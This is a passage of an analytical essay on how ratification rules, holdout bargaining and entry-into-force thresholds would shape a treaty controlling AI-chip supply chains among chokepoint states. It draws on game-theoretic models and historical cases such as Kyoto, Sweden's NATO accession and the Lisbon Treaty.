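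A state is also pivotal only if all the others ratify. A state that votes early has to guess whether they will, and the vote takes legislative time and political effort. Suppose we count that effort as a loss of 1 unit in the 5-and-8 example. The vote is then worth holding if the chance that all the other states ratify is above 6 per cent. If four other states each have an independent 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent, so the vote is still worth holding. With 43 others, as in the test-ban treaty, the chance would be only about 1 per cent even if each were 90 per cent likely to ratify. The short list of chokepoint states therefore helps preserve each state's incentive to ratify.

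### A state that prefers no treaty

The rule gives a state reason to ratify if it wants the treaty but would like others to bear the cost, but not if it would rather have no treaty. Suppose one of the five states faces a cost of 30 instead of 8. Even with full participation it would end up at −5, so it refuses and every state gets 0. Without the rule, the other four could have had 12 each, provided none of them chose to free-ride.

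Some states might lose from the treaty even if they stayed out. If the controls restricted chip sales to China, for example, China would be worse off whether or not it joined. It could not keep the treaty from entering into force under a low ratification threshold, but if it were on an all-must-ratify list, it could block the treaty by not ratifying.

Drafters often will not be able to tell these two kinds of state apart, because both delay. A government that would eventually accept the treaty can also pretend to prefer no treaty, hoping the others will offer it concessions.

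## Bargaining by the last state to ratify

Suppose the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany have ratified a chip treaty and the Netherlands has not. The Dutch government says it supports the treaty but can't yet get it through parliament. That may be true, or the government may already have the votes and be waiting to see what the others will offer. In the second case it is a holdout, a state that could ratify but delays in order to win concessions.

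The other four states would want to know whether the last government lacks the votes to ratify or is holding out for a concession. If it lacks the votes, a concession may be the only way to get them. If it is holding out, it might ratify without a concession if the others refuse to offer one.

### Holdouts and governments that lack the votes

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government chooses not to keep a bargain, from involuntary defection, in which it can't get the bargain ratified at home. A holdout tries to make its choice not to ratify look like an inability to get the treaty ratified at home.

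Negotiations don't reliably reveal whether a state that demands a concession needs it in order to ratify or would merely like it. Cope and Morrow (2021), in *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, model what states will disclose while they write a treaty. In their model, states are willing to say how they would like to settle trade-offs between issues, but not the minimum they need in order to ratify. Dutch negotiators might say truthfully that they care more about ASML's service contracts than about inspections, but they would not volunteer that parliament would accept the treaty as it stands.

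A government also has a reason to want limits on what it can concede. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet that loses him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If the seller knows about the bet, the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. A legislature can have the same effect. When the law limits what American negotiators may concede, and Congress will not meet in time to change it, foreign governments can see that the position is firm.

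Some governments create such a constraint on purpose, for instance by making public statements that would make any concession humiliating. Schelling warns that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using a constraint deliberately, by intuition or by accident. The tactic also risks deadlock. If the Dutch parliament resolves never to ratify without compensation and the US Congress resolves never to pay it, the treaty cannot enter into force.

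How much a domestic constraint helps a negotiator is less certain. Slapin's *Veto Power* (2011), a study of how European governments negotiate treaties, finds only some support for the idea that governments with difficult parliaments did better in the talks that produced the EU's Amsterdam Treaty. Macartan Humphreys concludes that negotiators gain from divisions at home on the issues they dispute with each other, but from unity at home on the issues where they agree. Iida's *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996) finds that the result is relatively even when both sides face constraints. Several chokepoint states have difficult legislatures, so their constraints may partly offset each other.

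Outsiders have some evidence of whether a government lacks the votes to ratify or is holding out for concessions. A shortage of votes is a more plausible explanation for a long delay from a Dutch minority coalition than from a South Korean president whose party controls the National Assembly. Outsiders can also check whether the government has scheduled a vote and whether its demand addresses its domestic opponents' objections. If Dutch legislators object to foreign inspectors but the government asks for lower American tariffs, it is probably holding out, although lower tariffs might win a few votes.

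### What the last state can charge

In the earlier example with a benefit of 5 and a burden of 8, each state gets 17 if all five ratify, for a total of 85. Now suppose four have ratified and the fifth refuses to do so without a payment. Assume that:

- the four bargain as a bloc and cannot withdraw their ratifications;
- the states can make side payments, which they value in the same units as the treaty's benefits;
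- everyone knows everyone else's payoffs;
- if the talks fail, every state gets 0.

If the two sides split the total equally, the last state gets 42.5 and the other four share the remaining 42.5, or about 10.6 each. The four would therefore pay the last state 25.5 on top of the 17 it would have had anyway.

An equal split is a common assumption in bargaining theory, and a more specific argument also supports it here. Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009), in *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, model a buyer who needs objects from several sellers, such as a railway company buying plots of land along its route. Once the buyer has all but one, it and the last seller take turns making offers. When neither is in a hurry, each gets about half the value of the whole project, however many sellers there were at the start. The four states that have ratified are in the position of the buyer.

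The result changes a great deal if one of the assumptions does.

| Change to the assumptions | Last state gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 10.6 |
| The last state can make one final offer | Almost 85 | Almost 0 |
| The four can withdraw, and all five bargain as equals | 17 | 17 |
| The four would go ahead without the fifth | 28.5 | 14.1 |

As the third row shows, the last state has power because it is the only one that can still block the treaty. Before anyone ratified, each of the five states could block it, but the first four gave up their vetoes by ratifying. If those four could credibly threaten to withdraw, they would regain their vetoes and the last state would lose its advantage.

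The fourth row uses the earlier payoffs of 12 for each of the four states and 20 for a free-riding fifth state, which total 68. The fifth state's ratification therefore adds only 17, and that state gets half of this, 8.5, on top of its 20.

### Why every state would rather be last

A state that expects to get 42.5 by ratifying last and 10.6 by ratifying earlier has a strong reason to wait. But the five states can't all be last, and giving each of them 42.5 would take 212.5, which is more than the 85 the treaty is worth.

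Suppose the treaty's value falls by 10 per cent for every year of delay. A government sure of ratifying last would gain more by waiting up to 13 years than by ratifying now as one of the first four, even if the treaty then took effect at once. If all five governments reason this way, none ratifies, and after two years they have already lost 16 of the 85.

*Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) shows how bargaining can cause delay even when nobody is hiding information. In its model, an organiser bargains with one participant at a time. If participants have enough bargaining power, the late ones can take a large share of the organiser's gains. The organiser is then unwilling to pay the early ones much, so they hold back. The more the project is worth to the organiser, the longer the expected delay. Delay also hurts the participants, who do best as a group when they give up much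 of their bargaining power.

That model applies only when the organiser doesn't need every participant, so those who hold back compete for the last places. Requiring every state to ratify removes this competition. Iaryczower and Oliveros cite earlier work by the economist Hongbin Cai on cases where everyone must agree. Cai found that patient players may settle at once or delay, depending on what each expects the others to do.

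Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a way to calculate how long a standoff might last. Two states both want an agreement but prefer different versions of it. Each waits for the other to give in, and the wait costs both of them. If the dispute isn't settled immediately, the expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) ÷ *r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]

where *x* − *y* is the difference between a state's better and worse version, *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what each loses per year without an agreement. Cooperation is worth 1 a year in total. Suppose the better version gives a state 0.6 of that and the worse one 0.4, each state loses 0.1 a year while they wait, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. The expected delay is four years. If the discount rate is 10 per cent, it is two years. If the two versions differ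 by only 0.1, it is a little under two years even at the lower rate.

States that care more about the future bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for longer. A treaty meant to govern chipmaking for decades would give the last state to ratify more reason to hold out than one that expired after five years. Fearon adds that states have no reason to bargain hard over an agreement they don't expect anyone to enforce. If all the chokepoint states ratified a strict treaty quickly and asked for nothing, that might be because they didn't expect to have to obey it.

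These models imply more waiting than the record shows. When Sweden applied to join NATO in 2022, all 30 members had to ratify its accession, and any of them could have tried to be last. Canada ratified on the day of the signing, and 28 members had ratified within three months. Most of them wanted Sweden in the alliance, and delaying would have caused ill will among governments they deal with every week. Most could also see that other members were more likely to ratify last. The incentive to wait probably matters mainly for the one or two states that already have a grievance or a reputation for being difficult.

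### When a holdout works

The other states will make concessions only if they believe the last state might really refuse to ratify. A government that has praised the treaty for two years and has a secure majority will find it hard to convince them of that.

The last state must also be able to tolerate the delay. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement has more bargaining power. The Netherlands might lose little while a chip treaty was pending, since ASML could keep selling under today's export rules. After a serious AI accident, the Dutch government, like others, would see more danger in each month without a treaty, and its threat to wait would be weaker.

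Bargaining can work only if the other states can give the last state something it wants. They can pay compensation or sign a trade agreement, but they can't easily satisfy a parliament that objects to having any foreign inspectors in the country's factories.

Finally, a holdout has leverage only if the other states have no good way to proceed without it. Menezes and Pitchford (2004), in *A model of seller holdout*, find that sellers hold out only if their objects are worth more to the buyer together than separately, and that holdout becomes more likely and more wasteful as this complementarity increases. Chokepoint states supply parts of one chain, so their controls are already complementary to some degree. An all-must-ratify rule makes them fully complementary in law, regardless of how complementary they are in practice.

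In Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, if the project keeps more than half its value without the last seller, there is an outcome in which everybody sells at once and the buyer keeps the whole gain. If it keeps less than half, the parties can still reach an agreement without costly delay, provided the sellers can see one another's offers. When offers are secret, the buyer gives up because the sellers no longer believe that it would walk away. The model has other, worse outcomes even with public offers, but it gives the four states some reason to negotiate publicly with the fifth.

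In Slapin's model of vetoes and exits, which state gives way depends on the harm exclusion would cause. One state wants a large change and the other, the laggard, wants a small one. Suppose the status quo is 0, the laggard's ideal policy is 20 and the ambitious state's is 80. If the laggard has an effective veto, the ambitious state can get at most 40, which is as far from the laggard's ideal as the status quo is. But the ambitious state can also tell the laggard to accept 80 or leave.

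| Cost to the laggard of being left out | Cost to the ambitious state of losing it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Any | The laggard accepts 80 |
| 20 to 60 | Above 40 | The ambitious state settles for 40 |
| 20 to 60 | Below 40 | The ambitious state goes ahead alone |

The laggard accepts 80 when being left out would hurt it more than moving 60 points from its ideal. If exclusion would hurt it less than that, the threat to leave is believable, and the ambitious state gives way only if losing the laggard would cost it more than the 40 points it concedes. (If exclusion costs the laggard less than 20, it prefers to leave even when the other side offers 40, unless it expects a permanent veto to be valuable later.)

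In 1978 Britain overestimated its position. According to research that Slapin cites, it sought better terms in talks on a European monetary system, and France and Germany replied that they would leave it out. By contrast, a treaty to control EUV machines would lose most of its value without the Netherlands, so a Dutch veto would be strong even without a rule that every chipmaking state must ratify. Germany, or Japan in the case of coatings, might have a strong veto only because of that rule.

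European referendums show that a state has less bargaining power when the others can proceed without it. Closa points out in an article for the Elcano Royal Institute that the Danish vote against Maastricht and the Irish vote against Nice forced the other governments to find new formulas, because neither treaty could take effect without every member. When Denmark in 2000 and Sweden in 2003 voted against adopting the euro, their decisions harmed no other member, and the EU did nothing. The comparison is imperfect because Denmark already had an exemption from the euro, but it fits the theory well.

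### What a chipmaking state could ask for

South Korea might ask for lasting American permission to ship tools to the plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. The Netherlands might want compensation for ASML. Japan might ask for a share of other countries' rare-earth stocks or a promise of joint retaliation if China restricted exports to it again. Japan and South Korea might seek firmer security guarantees from the United States. If China were on the list, it could demand the removal of existing export controls, or wording on Taiwan that Taipei would find hard to accept.

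Some of these requests would damage the treaty much more than others. If the last state in the payoff example wants 20 instead of 17, the others could exempt it from the controls altogether, which would give it 20 as a free-rider but reduce each of their payoffs from 17 to 12. Or they could pay it 3 in cash, at a cost of 0.75 each. The others lose much less by paying cash, but a legislature may find an exemption easier to approve because it doesn't appear in the budget.

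Any concession may also prompt more requests. Schelling notes that a negotiator with many similar deals to make can refuse a concession by saying he would have to give everyone the same. The four states could use this argument against the fifth, and it would be stronger if all five had agreed at signature that none would receive special terms. They might all want such a promise while none yet knew which would be last.

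Changing the treaty's text after four legislatures have approved it means asking them to vote again. The last state therefore usually has to accept a concession in the form of a side letter, a separate contract or a promise about a later treaty, and some promises turn out to be worth little.

### Maryland, Russia, Sweden's accession and President Klaus

Three of these four cases required every member to ratify. The fourth, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, needed ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55 per cent of the group's emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, withdrew in 2001. Russia had 17 per cent and the rest together had less than 47 per cent, so the protocol could not enter into force without Russia unless the United States reversed its decision.

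| Holdout | Demand | Concession | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, on the Articles of Confederation | Other states must give up their claims to western land | New York and Virginia offered land to the union | About two years after the twelfth of 13 states ratified, to March 1781 |
| Russia, on the Kyoto Protocol | More credit for its forests; no open demand on trade | A forest allowance almost twice as large; EU support for its entry to the World Trade Organization | Three years and eight months after the American withdrawal, to November 2004 |
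| Turkey, on Sweden's NATO accession | Action against Kurdish militants; American fighter jets | A tougher Swedish terrorism law and an end to arms restrictions; approval of a $23 billion F-16 sale | Almost 19 months after signature, to January 2024 |
| Hungary, on the same accession | An end to Swedish criticism of its democracy | Sale of four more Swedish Gripen fighters | 20 months after signature, to March 2024 |
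| President Klaus, on the EU's Lisbon Treaty | A Czech exemption from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights | A promise to add one to a later treaty | Six months after the Czech Senate's approval, to November 2009 |

The delays have different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable. It is also unclear how much each concession contributed to ratification.

Maryland had no western claims and feared that Virginia would sell its western land, cut taxes and draw people away. Several leading Marylanders had also invested in companies whose western land purchases Virginia refused to recognise. Virginia offered to cede land to Congress in January 1781, and Maryland's legislature voted to ratify a month later, before the transfer was settled. Congress didn't accept the conditions Virginia had attached, and Virginia completed the transfer only in 1784. Maryland might have ratified soon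 even without the offer, because British ships were raiding Chesapeake Bay. When it asked for French naval help, the French minister in Philadelphia urged it to ratify. In 1779 Virginia and Connecticut had been ready to start the confederation without Maryland, but Congress didn't do so.

Russia won its larger forest allowance within months of the American withdrawal, then waited three more years to ratify. In May 2004 the EU concluded a trade agreement with Russia, and President Putin said that the EU's flexibility would help to speed up ratification. Officials denied making a formal bargain. Russia also had its own reasons to ratify. Its emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990, so its target required no cuts and it could hope to sell its surplus allowances. But some of Putin's advisers fiercely opposed the protocol. A foreign government couldn't easily have known whether Russia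 was delaying to win concessions or because the Kremlin was divided, and it may have been both.

The fighter-jet sale is the clearest exchange among the four cases. Members of the US Congress had said they would block it until Turkey approved Sweden's accession, and President Erdoğan had said publicly that he expected the two to move together. The State Department approved the sale within a day or so of Erdoğan signing the ratification, although the Biden administration had maintained that the issues were separate. Sweden's new terrorism law is weaker evidence of a concession, because Sweden had begun preparing it before applying to join. Turkey could wait because the delay put Sweden at more risk than Turkey. The other allies partly avoided the delay when Finland, which had applied with Sweden, joined alone in April 2023.

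Hungary's case fits the theory less well. Its government had promised not to be the last to ratify, but became the last when Turkey ratified first. That left Hungary as the only target of everyone's pressure, and it approved Sweden's accession within about a month. Three days before the vote, the Swedish prime minister visited Budapest and the two governments announced that Hungary would buy Gripen aircraft. Hungary gained a visit and a purchase on agreed terms, which is modest for a state with the sole veto over a military alliance's expansion.

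The Czech government and both chambers of parliament supported the Lisbon Treaty, but President Václav Klaus refused to sign it. In October 2009 he demanded protection against property claims by Germans expelled after the Second World War. The prime minister could truthfully tell other governments that he couldn't deliver ratification, and they ended up bargaining over Klaus's terms. Schelling anticipated this in his example of a house buyer who bets a third party that he won't pay above a certain price. The seller can pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet.

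Klaus signed on 3 November, less than a week after the other leaders promised the exemption. The promise may have saved no time, because he could not sign until the Czech constitutional court ruled on a challenge to the treaty, which it rejected that same day. Klaus had also said in mid-October that he would not wait for a British election, after which a new government might have held a referendum and killed the treaty. The exemption never took effect, and a later Czech government dropped the request.

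Other states had already won concessions on the Lisbon Treaty. Slapin describes how Poland threatened a veto in 2007, before the treaty was signed, and delayed the full effect of new voting rules by ten years. After Irish voters rejected the treaty in a 2008 referendum, Ireland won guarantees, including one that every member state would keep its own European commissioner. The Irish government had wanted to ratify, so it was not holding out for these terms. A state can therefore gain at least as much from a real domestic obstacle as from an invented one.

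### Good signs and a higher price

In the earlier two-climate model, four ratifications raise the fifth state's chance of ratifying from 80 to 90 per cent. In the bargaining example, the same four ratifications let the fifth state demand 25.5 more than the treaty alone would give it. These results are compatible because the first concerns whether the state is able to ratify on the existing terms, and the second concerns how much it can demand for doing so.

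Suppose that one in ten states able to ratify would hold out if they came first, when holding out would gain them little, and that four in ten would if they came last.

| | First state | Fifth state, after four ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifies promptly | 72% | 54% |
| Could ratify but holds out | 8% | 36% |
| Cannot ratify | 20% | 10% |

On these invented figures, the last state is more likely than the first to be able to ratify, but less likely to do so promptly. The chance that a delaying state is holding out also rises, from 29 per cent for the first state to 78 per cent for the fifth.

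The other four governments can make the same calculation, which limits what the fifth can demand. The more easily they got the treaty through their own parliaments, the less they will believe a fifth government that says it can't, and they may then refuse to make a concession. But on these figures, more than 20% of delaying governments would be telling the truth, so the four could lose the treaty by refusing a concession that the fifth needed.

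## Lower thresholds and substitute states

Drafters can reduce a holdout's leverage by writing a treaty that can enter into force without it. They might require ratification by only four of five chokepoint states, or let one state take another's place. Either change makes entry into force more likely, but the treaty may then take effect without a state whose controls it needs. The worked figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

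### Removing a state or allowing an absence

If five states each have an independent 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all five ratify is 33 per cent. If the drafters take Germany off the list and require the other four, the chance rises only to 41 per cent, because any one of the four can still block the treaty by refusing. If they keep all five on the list and let any four bring the treaty into force, the chance is 74 per cent. That is the 33 per cent chance that all five ratify plus a 41 per cent chance that exactly four do.

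| Ratifications needed | Chance, independent states | Chance, two-climate model | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 44% | 27.4 months |
| Four named states | 41% | 50% | 25 months |
| Any four of the five | 74% | 70% | 15.4 months |
| Any three of the five | 94% | 88% | 9.4 months |

In the two-climate model, the shared political climate raises the treaty's chance of entering into force when all five states must ratify, but lowers it when any four are enough. Allowing one state to stay out helps most when only one refuses, and in a bad climate several tend to refuse together. The chance that at least four states ratify is 98 per cent in the good climate and 43 per cent in the bad one.

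The expected waits are calculated for five states that ratify independently, each taking 12 months on average. If any four can bring the treaty into force, the expected wait is 12 months shorter because the fifth ratification is no longer needed. The reduction is larger if one state is slow. If four states average 12 months and the fifth averages 36, the expected wait falls from 44 months to 19.

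If drafters know which state is least likely to ratify, they can get most of the benefit of a lower threshold by leaving that state off the required list. If four states each have a 95 per cent chance of ratifying and a fifth has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all five ratify is 41 per cent. Requiring only the four likely states raises the chance of entry into force to 81 per cent, and accepting any four of the five raises it to 90 per cent. Accepting any four helps more when nobody knows which state will refuse. In 2005, for example, observers expected a few states to reject the European Constitution but mostly named the wrong ones.

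### Free-riding under a four-of-five rule

In the example where each state's controls bring a benefit of 5 to everyone and a burden of 8 to that state, a treaty among four states gives each member 12 and the outsider 20. A government's best choice now depends on what the other four do. If exactly three of them ratify, its own ratification brings the treaty into force, and it gets 12 instead of 0. If all four ratify, the treaty enters into force without it, and it gets 20 by staying out but only 17 by joining.

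Staying out therefore gains 3 in one case and loses 12 in the other, so it makes sense only if the first case is more than four times as likely as the second. If each of the others independently has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the two cases are equally likely and the government should ratify. It should stay out only when each of the others has a chance above about 94 per cent. The temptation to free-ride is weak while entry into force is uncertain, but strong once four states have ratified. A government that expects this may announce early that it will never join, so that each of the other four knows its ratification is essential.

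Once the treaty is in force among four states, the fifth can still ask to be paid for joining. Splitting the gain equally, as in the earlier bargaining example, gives it 28.5 and each of the others 14.1. The fifth state therefore receives a payment of 11.5 on top of the 17 it gets from membership anyway, down from the 25.5 it could demand if all had to ratify. But the four may now have to pay even a state that isn't bluffing, because it really is better off outside.

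They could instead penalize staying out. In this example, any penalty above 3 would lead the fifth state to join without being paid, provided the others were willing to impose it.

### When the missing state is indispensable

This assumes that four states' controls are worth having. If the controls are worthless unless all five states take part, a treaty among four leaves each member with a burden of 8 and no benefit. If each state has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the average expected payoff is then 5.6 under the all-must-ratify rule and 2.9 under the four-of-five rule. The lower threshold makes the treaty more likely to enter into force, but much of the added probability comes from treaties that are worse than no treaty.

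A lower threshold also strengthens the missing state's bargaining position. Suppose the treaty already binds four states, and a fifth, whose controls are essential, offers to join. If the talks fail, each of the four keeps losing 8. An equal split of the gain from agreement then gives the fifth state 58.5 and each of the others 6.6. The fifth state therefore gets more than it would if all five had to ratify, even though that rule was thought to give it too much power. The four can avoid this if they can suspend their controls quickly.

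How much a treaty loses depends on which state is absent. Leaving aside Taiwan, which cannot ordinarily ratify, the position is roughly this:

| Missing state | Nearest substitute | What the treaty would fail to control |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | None for EUV machines | New machines for printing the finest circuits |
| United States | None soon for Nvidia's designs or the main design software | Most AI chip designs and many manufacturing tools |
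| South Korea | Micron, an American firm, for part of the supply | Most high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | American firms for some tools; few firms for the most advanced coatings | Some tools and many materials |
| Germany | Dutch licences on finished EUV machines | Parts for a rival to ASML |

Germany is the easiest of the five to do without, at least for a treaty about finished machines. The Netherlands is much harder, although a treaty without it would still be of some use at first. A buyer that obtained an EUV machine would still need other countries' tools and materials, and probably years of work, before it could make advanced chips in quantity. Drafters might accept the Netherlands' absence for a year or two if they had good reason to expect it to join later.

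### Six entry clauses and their results

Several treaties, and one constitution, have been written so that they could start without every intended member.

| Agreement | Rule for starting | Date of entry into force | Absent at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, 1787 | Nine of 13 states | Ninth ratification in June 1788; government began in 1789 | North Carolina and Rhode Island |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states, followed by a 180-day wait | 29 April 1997 | Russia, among others |
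| Fiscal Compact, 2012 | Any 12 of the 17 euro-area states | 1 January 2013 | Five euro-area states |
| Unified Patent Court Agreement, 2013 | 13 EU states, including the three with the most European patents in force in 2012 | 1 June 2023 | Seven signatories, besides Britain, which had withdrawn |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2016 | All 12 signatories or, after two years, at least six with 85% of their combined 2013 GDP | Never | – |
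| Its successor, 2018 | Six signatories or half of them, whichever is fewer | 30 December 2018 | Five of 11 signatories |

### Nine American states

The men who drafted the US Constitution had seen the Articles of Confederation take three and a half years to win every state's approval. CSAC's *The Magical Number Nine and the Ratification of the Constitution* (2022), from a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, describes their debate about a replacement rule. Delegates suggested seven, eight, nine, ten and thirteen states. Only Maryland voted for thirteen, and ten lost by seven states to four. Nine had the advantage of being familiar, because the Articles already required nine states for decisions such as declaring war. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania wanted a higher number if the ratifying states did not border one another, since a scattered union would be worth less than a connected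 one. A chip treaty has the same difficulty, because the value of four ratifications can vary greatly depending on which states ratify.

Under Article VII of the US Constitution, nine ratifications were enough to establish it "between the States so ratifying the Same". In *Must All Join?* (2004), a paper for RAND, James Thomson argues that the Constitution would almost certainly have failed if it had needed every state's agreement. Rhode Island rejected it in a referendum, and North Carolina's convention adjourned without ratifying.

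The lower threshold also changed the question that doubtful states faced. Virginia's governor, Edmund Randolph, still had objections, but he told his state's convention that eight ratifications had left only "the single question of Union or no Union". Virginia ratified by 89 votes to 79. Its delegates had not yet heard that New Hampshire had become the ninth state days before, so they were acting on the expectation that the threshold would be met. New York's convention knew that it had been met, and ratified by 30 votes to 27.

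Supporters of the US Constitution had some control over the order in which states voted. *Moving Away from Unanimity* (Closa Montero, 2011) cites research by the political scientist William Riker showing that they arranged for friendly states to vote early and sceptical ones late. Virginia and New York came tenth and eleventh, too late to stop the new government from forming.

The US Constitution's legal minimum of nine ratifications was probably below the practical one. The legal scholar Rob Natelson argues that ratification by nine states would have produced a "dead letter" unless they included Virginia or New York. A threshold can deny an important state a legal veto, but the other states may still be unable to do much without that state.

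North Carolina joined in November 1789, after the new government had started work. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade. All 13 states eventually ratified, but the last two did so under pressures that a unanimity rule would not have created.

### Twelve euro-area states

The Fiscal Compact committed euro-area governments to nearly balanced budgets. Amending the European Union's treaties required every member's consent, and Britain refused, so the other governments negotiated a separate treaty with its own entry rule. Closa Montero reports that the first draft required ratification by nine of the 17 euro-area states, the second by 15 and the later ones by 12. Under Article 14 of the *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union*, the treaty would enter into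 force on 1 January 2013 if any 12 euro-area states, whatever their size, had ratified it by then, or at the start of the month after the twelfth ratification if that came sooner.

The ratification dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on stability, coordination and governance in the economic and monetary union* show when the treaty would have entered into force under the other thresholds. The table assumes that the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after the last ratification it needs.

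| Ratifications needed | State that completes the number | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | France | 1 December 2012 |
| 12 | Finland | 1 January 2013 |
| 15 | Malta | 1 July 2013 |
| All 17 | Belgium | 1 April 2014 |

Based on these dates, requiring all 17 ratifications would have delayed the treaty by 15 months. The real delay might have been shorter, because the last five governments had less reason to hurry once their ratifications were unnecessary. It could also have been longer, because each of them could have used its veto to bargain. The Netherlands, which would be very important to a chip treaty, was the sixteenth to ratify, 19 months after signing.

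Closa Montero argues for a rule short of unanimity mainly because it makes a refusing state bear the consequences of its own decision. Danish voters' rejection of the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 set off a currency crisis that forced several other countries, but not Denmark, to devalue. Under the Fiscal Compact's rule, a state that refused after 12 others had ratified would mainly harm itself.

From March 2013, governments that had not ratified the treaty also could not get new loans from the euro area's rescue fund. Ireland was relying on emergency loans when it held a referendum on the treaty in 2012, and TheJournal.ie reports that more than 60 per cent voted yes. Irish voters had at first rejected two earlier European treaties that could not take effect without Ireland's ratification. The prospect of losing access to the rescue fund may explain the difference better than the lower threshold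 does.

### Sixty-five states and a deadline for the US Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require any particular state to ratify before it entered into force. According to the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry Into Force*, it would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify in the autumn of 1996. Environment Hawaii's *U.S. Senate Has Not Yet Ratified International Chemical Weapons Treaty* notes that neither the United States nor Russia had ratified by then. Those two countries held the largest declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, so the convention was about to enter into force without the states whose participation mattered most.

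The fixed starting date seems to have hurried many governments. The first 65 ratifications took almost four years, or about 1.4 a month. Another 22 states ratified during the 180-day wait, or about 3.7 a month.

One of the 22 was the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* explains that Washington had to join before the convention took effect to be sure of a strong role in its early work. The convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997), the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it took effect. Russia ratified that November.

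US ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 is the best evidence that a low threshold can bring in a reluctant power, though it is only one case. The United States had already agreed with Moscow in 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons, so joining required it to give up less than joining a chip treaty might. Two years after ratifying the convention, the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty under the same procedure. That treaty could not enter into force without the United States, so the Senate faced no deadline. If the United States had stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, the treaty would not have covered the American stockpile, and the other members would have had no easy way to add it.

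### How a GDP test gave two countries a veto

The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a trade agreement that 12 countries signed in February 2016. Under Article 30.5 of Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, the agreement would enter into force if all 12 signatories completed their procedures. If they hadn't done so within two years, six would be enough, provided those six had produced at least 85 per cent of the group's combined GDP in 2013.

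The second test in effect required both the United States and Japan to ratify, although the clause named neither. The United States accounted for about 60 per cent of the signatories' combined GDP and Japan for about 18 per cent, so the remaining eleven could reach only about 40 per cent without the United States, or about 82 per cent without Japan. When President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, the agreement could not enter into force.

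The remaining eleven governments suspended some of its provisions and signed the rest as a new agreement in March 2018. Under the new rule, described in *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), six signatories or half of them, whichever is smaller, must ratify. The rule contains no economic test. Australia became the sixth to ratify on 31 October 2018, and the agreement took effect on 30 December for Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Singapore, according to Orbitax's *Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement to Enter into Force* (2018).

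The revival took less than two years from the American withdrawal, which shows that cooperation can continue after a required state refuses. But the eleven countries could trade profitably with one another whether or not America joined. The remaining chokepoint states might find an AI treaty much less worth reviving without the Netherlands or the United States.

### A criterion that replaced Britain but not Germany

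The Unified Patent Court hears patent disputes for a group of EU countries. Under Article 89 of the European Patent Office's *Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2013), 13 states had to ratify before the agreement could enter into force, including the three "in which the highest number of European patents had effect" in the year before signature. The agreement did not name these three states. Governments signed it in February 2013, so patent counts from 2012 determined which states qualified. Entry into force also depended on changes to an EU regulation on courts' jurisdiction.

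At first the three states were Germany, France and the United Kingdom (Bristows, *Finland becomes 9th country to ratify the UPC Agreement*, 2016). Britain ratified in 2018, then withdrew in 2020 after leaving the European Union. Because the clause referred to EU member states, the other governments read it as now meaning the three leading states among the remaining members. Italy was next in the ranking and had already ratified, so it replaced Britain without delay. If the agreement had named Britain, the remaining governments would probably have had to amend it.

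The criterion did not resolve the delay in Germany. From spring 2018, Germany's was the only required ratification missing. A complaint to its constitutional court had held up the process since 2017, and in 2020 the court annulled parliament's approval because the vote had lacked the necessary two-thirds majority. Parliament voted again, and the court rejected further challenges in 2021. Germany then withheld its instrument of ratification until the new court was ready to open. *BREAKING NEWS* (Kluwer Patent blogger, 2023) reports that Germany ratified on 17 February 2023, which set entry into force for 1 June.

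The two cases differ because Britain had left the group the criterion applied to, while Germany still belonged to it. A state that stayed in the EU and refused to ratify would have kept its veto as long as it ranked in the top three. Such a criterion protects a treaty when circumstances change, but not when a state that still meets the criterion refuses to ratify.

### A required core plus any two others

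Drafters could require ratification by the United States, the Netherlands and any two of Japan, South Korea and Germany. If each state has an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of entry into force is 57 per cent if the states act independently, or 60 per cent in the two-climate model. The expected wait is about 20 months. These figures fall between those for requiring all five states and those for requiring any four, because the rule allows only one absence, and only from the three states whose absence the treaty might survive.

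The two core states keep their vetoes and can still demand as much for ratifying last. Japan, South Korea and Germany lose theirs, but they are not substitutes for one another. If South Korea does not ratify, the treaty starts without covering the two firms that make most high-bandwidth memory, and ratification by Japan and Germany does not make up for that. Drafters worried about memory would have to move South Korea into the core, which would leave only Japan and Germany optional and bring the rule close to requiring every state to ratify.

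Taiwan cannot be part of the core, but entry into force could also depend on a side agreement with Taipei. If that agreement also had an 80 per cent chance, the overall chance of entry into force would fall from 57 to 46 per cent.

### A share of production capacity

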